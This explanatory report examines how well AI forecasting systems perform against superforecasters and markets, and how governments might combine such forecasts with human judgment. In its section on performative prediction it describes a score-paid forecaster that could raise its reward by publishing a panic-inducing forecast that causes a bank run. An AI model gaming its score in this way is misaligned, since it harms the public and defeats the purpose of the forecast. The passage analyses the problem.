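Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete on the same questions. People finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's system came third. According to de Neufville, by 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called Laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. About a month earlier, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

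Cup rankings are weaker evidence than FutureEval. De Neufville compares them to exhibition results, and luck plays a large part in them. Midway through the summer, only two of the people who had reached the top ten in spring were there again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th.

Rankings also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) adds that it was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

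### A human record from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the ForecastBench result. It has a commercial interest, but its objections deserve attention. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing it with the scores of machines that keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has them work in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives, and it cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

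ForecastBench tries to correct for the two-year gap by adjusting for question difficulty. In the institute's simulations, where forecasters' true abilities were known, the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores. The institute accepts, however, that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

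FutureEval avoids most of this problem because its professionals answer new questions each season and can confer. When Good Judgment published its criticism in July, it could point out that Metaculus's professionals had won every comparison by a large margin. That is no longer true after the spring and summer results. An outdated human score may still make AI forecasters look better than they are on ForecastBench, but it cannot explain why they also drew level with the professionals on FutureEval.

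Good Judgment also argues that the questions suit machines. It notes that the institute's examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters raised similar doubts in a survey by the institute. One superforecaster added that if enough systems take the test, a system will eventually beat the human score by chance.

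The spring FutureEval results give this some support. The bots scored 3.47 on numeric questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. But the last figure is based on only nine questions, and Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight.

### Are the machines copying the market?

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include a price from each question's source platform, and this price is already a forecast. For example, a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of about 36%. A system could therefore do well by repeating the price. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

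In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. The due-date price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts and somewhat more accurate, but even repeating the older price would have matched or beaten 75% of the entries on the leaderboard.

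Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 market questions, 0.017 better than the market price's 0.100, and Cassi beat the market price by 0.022 on its own questions. Each advantage would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus argues that it is fair to treat each as a single test because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi for leading the same leaderboard.

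The institute can answer much of this criticism. It had already reported that the best models in its early tests could see the market's forecast, and that models that could not see it did worse. Its main leaderboard also measures each entry against the market price, so a system can rank above the market only by being more accurate. The superforecasters saw prices too, and mentioned them in some of their written explanations. The criticism is therefore weak evidence that either side had an unfair advantage.

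It is unclear how well the systems would perform without a market price to start from. The institute runs its own basic models with and without the price. On the ForecastBench index, where an uninformed guess scores 50, they score 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Simply repeating the price would score 70.9. The leading entries have much better search and reasoning than these basic models, but no one has published a similar comparison for them. Performance without a price matters to governments because many of their questions have no market.

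The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market, and its output for one meeting described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they were at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

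It is sensible for an AI forecaster to use market prices, since they contain information. Flahavan reports that the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than actively traded prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. Where a good market exists, an institution should check whether a system adds to the price in this way, rather than rely on a high score alone.

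### What a score of 68.9 means

The best specialised AI systems score about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, but both fall well short of the 100 that a perfect forecaster would score. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

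Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not. Such a forecaster is always on the right side of 50% but never very confident. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, so an index of 68.9 corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of about 0.097.

A bolder forecaster can earn almost the same score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers every question with either 89% or 11% has an expected Brier score of about 0.098 and is on the wrong side of 50% on about one question in nine. A ministry that treated every 89% forecast as certain would regularly be wrong, whether the forecast came from a person or a machine.

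The index is also relative, because the institute ties it to the market's average error. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August as new questions raised that error, although the superforecasters' forecasts had not changed since 2024. A target such as "at least 70 on ForecastBench" would therefore require different levels of accuracy at different times.

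An AI forecaster that is only as accurate as the best humans can still be the better choice because it costs less. Grove and Meehl argued for using the cheaper of two equally accurate methods, and their argument is stronger here because the difference in cost is larger. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasts cost a few dollars each, so a ministry could ask hundreds of questions that it would never have paid people to answer.

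Harford points out that an institution may lose something by buying a forecast instead of producing one. Preparing a forecast or a set of scenarios brings experts and decision makers together to think about what could happen. Research by Tetlock and colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These benefits come from making forecasts, so an institution does not get them by buying an equally good forecast for less money.

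### Can machines pull ahead?

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, even the best possible forecast, 60%, has an expected Brier score of 0.24.

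Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction has held so far. FutureEval comes closest to the test they describe, because its professionals can work together, and the bots have not overtaken them. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not say how large a difference would be meaningful, and FutureEval mixes political questions with many others. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI for research, so a future tie might be between bots and people who depend on similar models. Such a tie would not support Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which is about people with simple tools.

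Astral Codex Ten, which disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan on most things, treats the prediction as a good test. If bots match the best people and then stop improving, skilled people may be near the limit. If the trend in Metaculus's data continues, bots should be well ahead by mid-2027. The tiny change between spring and summer 2026 fits either possibility.

Several more seasons of near-ties would support the prediction if language models kept improving at other work in the meantime. Superforecasters seem to be more accurate than market prices, which is slight evidence that there is still room to improve, at least for anyone who can do no better than the market.

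Comparisons limited to politics would be more informative. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI companies (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic) alongside those of Metaculus users and invited experts. But the experts' forecasts cover only six main events, too few to distinguish forecasters whose accuracy is this similar.

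## Does a good record on test questions carry over to the questions governments ask?

A typical tournament question asks whether an event will happen within a few weeks or months. Anyone can check the answer later, and the forecasts rarely affect it. A finance ministry is more likely to ask what a fuel tax would do to employment over ten years. The ministry will decide whether to impose the tax, and nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice. In early 2026 Good Judgment argued that the ForecastBench questions with known answers leaned towards short-term topics with plenty of data. Skill at finding and weighing facts should help with both kinds of question, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how much.

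### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event occurs or a government adopts some policy. A ministry can ask for one forecast with the policy and one without it, then compare them. The comparison can mislead, because governments often adopt policies in response to bad conditions.

Suppose a government is considering a wage subsidy to protect jobs, and there is a 50% chance of a downturn. Ministers can see early signs of a downturn, so they are much more likely to adopt the subsidy if one is coming. This invented table shows how many of 100 possible futures have high unemployment.

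| | Downturn coming | No downturn coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy adopted | 20 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 21 of 50 |
| Subsidy not adopted | 7 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 15 of 50 |

The subsidy lowers the risk of high unemployment from 70% to 50% in a downturn, and from 20% to 10% otherwise. A perfect conditional forecaster would still put the chance of high unemployment at 42% if the government adopts the subsidy and 30% if it does not, because most of the futures with a subsidy also have a downturn. A minister might wrongly conclude from these forecasts that the subsidy destroys jobs.

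The minister needs two causal forecasts, which estimate what would happen if the government adopted the subsidy, or didn't, whatever the conditions. If all 100 futures had the subsidy, 30 would have high unemployment, and if none did, 45 would.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is essentially a combination of conditional ones. In the example, the forecaster would estimate the risk for each of the four combinations of subsidy and downturn, then average the results, weighting them by the overall 50% chance of a downturn. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, although nobody has studied how well it works. The method depends on including every important circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome, and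 officials may not know what those are.

### Tests in replayable worlds

Around late 2025, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the concept, according to Alexander. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

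Real events are poorly suited to such tests because each happens only once. The institute therefore planned to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing before replaying it and measure the effect.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large results, from 24 language models. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times from that point. A model read a report on the game and estimated the probability of an outcome, then learned one true fact about later turns and estimated it again. When the fact made a real difference to the probability, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but they judged the size of the adjustment so poorly that their new forecasts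 were, on average, no better than their old ones. None of them beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the outcome's frequency in other games.

The models also lost to that kind of rule on ordinary questions about the game where no outcome was a clear favourite, so conditional reasoning was not their only problem. The researchers asked for the lowest available reasoning setting and the models had no search tools, so a full forecasting system might do considerably better.

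For causal questions, the team used an epidemic simulator instead of the game. The models read about an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast how many new infections there would be if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of them were vaccinated the next day. All 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations based on the same report.

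This experiment leaves out the difficulty in the subsidy example. The researchers imposed the vaccine themselves, so the models did not have to account for the possibility that a government had vaccinated people because the outbreak was already severe. Epidemics also follow fairly well-understood equations, unlike most social policies.

Seventeen of the models also had ForecastBench scores. Those with better scores tended to do better on the vaccine questions, with a correlation of 0.45, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.88, so the data are consistent with either a strong relationship or none.

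### Rare events and long horizons

Governments often ask about unlikely disasters, such as a coup or a banking collapse. Ordinary scores barely change when forecasts on these questions are wrong. If the true risk is 1.5% and a forecaster gives 5%, it overstates the risk more than threefold, but its expected Brier score is only about 0.001 worse than if it had given 1.5%.

Lee and colleagues measured such errors with Micropolis, an open version of the game *SimCity*, which let them replay the same situation many times. They asked models 940 questions about events that had at most a 5% chance of happening, and 1.5% on average. Every model overestimated the risk, with average forecasts from 5% to 30%, though the more capable models overestimated it less. A ministry that used such a forecaster to watch for hundreds of possible crises would receive many false alarms.

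Over long horizons, the models tended to underestimate how large a quantity could become. In the Freeciv test, they estimated a value that the outcome should have had only a 25% chance of exceeding. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded that value 56% of the time. The models made the same error in forecasts of real measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts twenty weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded the equivalent value 82% of the time.

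### The failure to foresee AI progress

Forecasters can fail when conditions change, as recent AI progress shows. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September, AI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

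One miss of this kind proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but there have been many others. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

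Some forecasts of AI progress were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, in which respondents predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

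Todd attributes the early errors partly to uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Metaculus instructs its bots to assume that the world changes slowly. This assumption usually improves forecasts, but it makes them worse when the pace of change has increased.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" and that people will keep an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing. AI progress is a reasonable test of that claim, and human superforecasters also forecast it poorly.

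Predicting faster progress everywhere would not have fixed the problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, shows that some well-known projections were far too high. The AI 2027 scenario implied that AI could complete tasks more than 100 times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use.

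A forecaster who does well in one area may not do well in another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions about AI. The technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a bot's answer in a tournament, which doesn't change any country's policy, a government's forecast can change people's behaviour and therefore the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction.

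Some forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict. The property company Zillow publishes estimates of house prices, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that these estimates directly affect sale prices. If buyers and sellers both treat an estimate as the fair price, it will look accurate partly because they trusted it.

Other forecasts prompt action that makes them wrong, and can be useful for that reason. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases.

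The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that people's reactions to forecasts invalidated all economic forecasts published with authority. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that three later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that is correct once its own effect is included. Suppose the chance of hospitals running out of beds is 0.8 − 0.6 × the published forecast, because people take more care when the forecast is higher. Publishing a forecast of 80% would lower the chance to 32%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct, because the chance would then be 50%.

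A forecast that stays accurate after people act on it is certain to exist only if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. In Boeken and colleagues' simplified Covid example, the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any forecast above 50% then leads to no surge, and any other forecast leads to one, so no forecast can be right.

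A forecaster can solve this problem with two conditional forecasts, one of a surge without distancing and one of no surge with it. Both remain true whatever the government decides, as long as the forecast affects cases only through that decision. If a frightening forecast makes people stay at home anyway, the prediction for no distancing will be wrong. There must also be no other cause that drives both the decision and the outcome, as the downturn did in the subsidy example.

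Even a correct forecast can do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions when forecasts affect outcomes, but that these predictions are not always desirable. Suppose a regulator publishes a 40% chance of a bank run, and the real chance is then 40%. If the regulator published 95% instead, customers would panic and the chance would become 95%. Both forecasts would be correct, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the second about 0.05, where lower is better. A forecaster whose pay depended on its Brier score would earn more by causing the panic. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, standard scoring rules cannot ensure correct forecasts when forecasts affect outcomes.

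Scores can also penalise useful warnings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict an illness so that they can prevent it. If the treatment works, the warning will look like a mistake.

### When many agencies use the same model

When a foreign ministry, a finance ministry and an intelligence service all expect a neighbouring country to default on its debt, their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three asked the same model than if they reached that view independently.

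A second forecast adds less the more closely its errors match those of the first. Averaging n equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ multiplies the typical error of a single forecast by √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n). With ten forecasts whose errors are unrelated, the typical error falls to about 32% of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.8 it falls only to about 91%, and averaging ten copies of one forecast does not reduce it at all.

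Agencies that use different models may still make the same errors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, all 24 models overestimated rare events, and all 28 in the measles test gave upper estimates that were too low. Nobody appears to have measured how closely errors match across real agencies, but these results suggest that models can share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

People share biases too, as the forecasts of AI progress showed, but they do not all read the same things. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 40% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2030. The median for both experts and superforecasters on the same panel was about 20%. Mayland gave weight to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company might be a year and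 a half from solving one, and suggested that some panellists might never have seen it. A disagreement like this can lead an official to a fact worth checking, whereas agencies that all rely on one system's search results may never discover what it missed.

### How analysts use forecasts

*A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) describes how American intelligence agencies have struggled to use even human crowd forecasts systematically in their analytic reports. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed many current and former national security officials and recommended that analysts state explicit percentages and that combined forecasts come with context.

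In May 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which says that forecasting should add to established techniques and not replace them. One such technique is scenario planning, in which analysts work through several possible futures. Forecasting adds precisely worded questions and explicit probabilities.

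*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and Metaculus, sets out a procedure for combining expert scenarios with forecasts. Experts write scenarios and identify early signs that each one is developing. They turn those signs into questions with checkable answers and keep the questions from which decision makers would learn most. Forecasters give probabilities and reasons, which the analysts use to update the scenarios before briefing policymakers. If an answer contradicts an important assumption, the analysts reconsider the scenario.

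If a forecaster's record consists mostly of short-term questions, a sensible way to use it is to ask short-term questions that bear on the long-term concern. A ministry worried about a currency collapse in five years could ask whether the central bank's reserves will fall below a certain level by June. The forecaster's record is relevant to that question, but experts must still judge how reserves are connected to a collapse, and the record does not test their judgment.

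The procedure also gives officials the reasons for a forecast, much as Bright Line Watch publishes the AI companies' rationales beside their probabilities. A language model's written explanation may not show how it reached its number, but officials can check the facts it cites. Harford, however, compares relying on an AI forecast to having a language model write one's essay. An official who has read the reasons without working them out may not recognise which news should change the forecast.

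A forecast given without its reasons can mislead even when it is correct. Mayland put the chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027 at 2%, almost entirely because of how the panel's question defined "solved". A solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had accepted it, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The September 2026 solution therefore cannot count before late 2028. An official who saw only the 2% would probably have concluded that AI was far from solving such a problem.

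## When does adding human judgment to a machine forecast help, and when does it hurt?

Combining a machine forecast with a person's judgment can give a more accurate forecast than either alone, because some of the person's errors cancel some of the machine's. It can also make a good forecast worse. The result depends on how accurate each forecaster is, how similar their errors are, and how much weight each one gets.

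### The arithmetic of combining two forecasts

Suppose a machine and an economist both forecast inflation, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let m be the typical size of the machine's error, h the typical size of the economist's, and r the correlation between their errors. If the machine's forecast gets a weight of w and the economist's gets 1 − w, the error variance of the mixture (its average squared error) is

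w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how to choose the weights that make this as small as possible, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. For two forecasts, the best weight on the machine is

w = (h² − rmh) ÷ (m² + h² − 2rmh)

If the economist is less accurate than the machine, the economist's view should get a positive weight only when r is below m/h. For example, if m is 1 and h is 1.5, the cut-off is 0.67. The machine alone then has an error variance of 1.

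| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the machine | Error variance of the best mix | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.41 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the economist can improve the forecast, but a plain average gives the economist too much weight and does slightly worse than the machine alone. At 0.8, the ministry should ignore the economist's figure.

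When two forecasters are equally accurate, their forecasts should get equal weight, and the average beats either one whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now almost equally accurate on public tests. Even if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts would cut the error variance by 10%.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster with different errors can be more useful than a stronger one with the same errors. If the ministry in the example added a second machine as accurate as the first, and the two machines' errors had a correlation of 0.9, their average would have an error variance of 0.95. Adding the less accurate economist instead, with errors correlated at 0.3 with the first machine's, would give a variance of 0.87.

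In practice, an institution has to estimate the weights from past forecasts and may estimate them badly. *Forecast combinations* describes a long-standing puzzle in which simple averages often beat weights that should be better in theory. Bates and Granger also suggested a simpler method, which ignores the correlation and weights each forecaster by the inverse of its past squared error. In the example, this method gives the machine a weight of 69%, and the error variance is 0.88 at a correlation of 0.3, almost as low as with the best weights, but 1.20 at a correlation of 0.8.

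*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) estimated the best weights for combining Bridgewater's AI system with prediction-market prices, which reflect the judgments of many traders. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the best mix put 67% on the market and 33% on the machine. Its Brier score was 0.106, against 0.111 for the market alone and 0.126 for the machine alone. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the market's errors and the machine's. Mixing still helped because, when two forecasters are this close in accuracy, combining them can beat the better one as long as the correlation is below about 0.94.

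On ForecastBench's market questions, the machine clearly beat the market, scoring 0.075 to its 0.097 (lower is better). A fitted mix of the two forecasts gave the market a weight of 14%. But the mix scored 0.079 on questions not used to set the weights, so the machine would have done better alone.

Combining a person's forecast with a machine's is harder to justify when nobody knows how good the machine is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that even then, giving the machine a small weight is certain to help if its forecast is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the person can be sure of a gain only if the machine is good enough, or the person bad enough, to outweigh the overlap.

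Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's. On the results of 43 social-science experiments, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.22. People were more accurate, and adding GPT-5's forecasts to theirs cut their error by less than 3%. On ForecastBench questions the correlation was 0.96, but the human forecasts in that dataset had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice that of someone who always answers 50%. Such poor scores suggest a problem with the data, so the 0.96 deserves little weight. Byun and Wilder also tried prompting the model to think differently from people, but only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative.

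### When people choose the weights

Most officials look at a machine's forecast and settle on an answer without using a formula to combine it with their own view. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision.

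Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. This can happen only if people weight the two poorly, because the best weighting can never do worse than the better one alone.

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. People were right 55% of the time on the reviews, and the combination 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

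When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, combinations of humans and AI did worse by 0.27 than the better of the two alone. On creative tasks such as writing, they did better by 0.19, but this gain was not statistically significant. Forecasting is more like the first kind of task, and MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists demand forecasting among the tasks on which combinations often did worse than AI alone.

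These comparisons use a demanding standard, since an institution may not know in advance whether its staff or the machine will forecast better. The experiments also provide little evidence about averaging by formula, where nobody chooses the weight case by case.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The agents did nearly all the work, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely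 different studies.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, but it fits Sawyer's 1966 advice to clinicians. For example, an analyst could rate how united a foreign cabinet is, and the model could convert that rating into a probability.

Feedback on outcomes may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the earlier experiments and found that AI explanations were associated with better combined human and AI performance when people learned the outcomes, and with worse performance when they did not. An explanation can make a wrong forecast sound convincing, and people need to see results to learn which explanations to trust.

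### Broken-leg cues

The strongest argument for letting people overrule a formula is that they sometimes know a decisive fact the formula leaves out, called a broken-leg cue. The term comes from Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies. Meehl agreed that someone who learns the man has broken his leg should overrule the formula.

The example is persuasive because the fact and its effect are both certain, and the equation plainly left the fact out. Most facts that make officials want to override a forecast are less clear. A defendant's apparent remorse may not be sincere, and even sincere remorse may have little effect on reoffending.

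A small number of mistaken overrides can cancel the benefit of the correct ones. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases, and 20 of them contain a real broken-leg cue that makes the formula wrong. An official who overrides the formula in all 20 gains 20 correct predictions. But if the official also reverses it in 100 ordinary cases, where it is right 80% of the time, 80 correct predictions become 20, a loss of 60. At that rate, about 33 such reversals would cancel the gain from the 20 correct overrides.

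People find too many "broken legs" (unusual facts that justify overriding a forecast) because every case is unusual in some way, and people are good at explaining why that matters. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) retells an example from December 2003, when Saddam Hussein was captured. The price of US government bonds rose after the news and fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason for both movements. People tend to prefer such stories to a statistical forecast that treats the movements as noise, because the stories are more interesting.

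With language-model forecasters, there are fewer cases where only a person can spot an unusual fact that should change the forecast. Alur and colleagues give the example of a news report that a building's foundations are shifting, which a statistical model of nearby property prices would miss. A language model that searches the news could find that report. Officials would then have an advantage mostly when they know unpublished facts, such as what a minister said in a private meeting.

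### Adjusting company forecasts

Companies provide some of the best evidence on adjustments, because they forecast demand for thousands of products and soon learn how much they sold. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining the model's forecast with the manager's always did better than using either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. Blattberg and Hoch recommended a simple rule of 50% model and 50% manager.

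Equal weights worked here because the models were simple and used company databases, so managers could know useful things that the models lacked, and neither was much more accurate than the other. If the model were much better, equal weights would be a mistake. The rule also fixes the manager's influence in advance, whereas in many companies a planner sees the computer's forecast and changes it at will.

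Fildes and Goodwin studied how people adjusted statistical forecasts at four companies based in Britain, using more than 60,000 forecasts. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and a food manufacturer adjusted 91%. At the three companies that were not retailers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a planner who makes a large change risks embarrassment and so needs a good reason, such as reliable news of a lost customer. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes only to show that they were doing something.

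Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

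At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, partly because the planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. They had mixed a forecast with a judgment about which error was worse, without telling anyone. A caseworker who raises a risk estimate "to be on the safe side" does the same. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely outcome first and then allow for the costs of each error.

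Later research is less encouraging about what planners know. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Instead, planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

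Planners may still be useful in a narrower role. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) found that planners are bad at judging how large upward adjustments should be, and it proposes a method that limits their involvement. The method was about as accurate as ordinary methods and took 38% less time in an online experiment.

An adjustment can also be judged by its effect on profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Allowing merchants to override the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment also confirmed that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily raise profits, so a company that measured only accuracy could reach the wrong conclusion about overrides.

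Economic forecasting is close to the work a ministry does. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared economists' adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same models. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions. But the models of that time could not process news reports, as a modern AI forecaster can, so an economist would have less to add today.

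### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

People can give a machine's forecasts too little weight, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. This is called algorithm aversion. They can also give the forecasts too much weight and fail to check them against other evidence, which is called automation bias.

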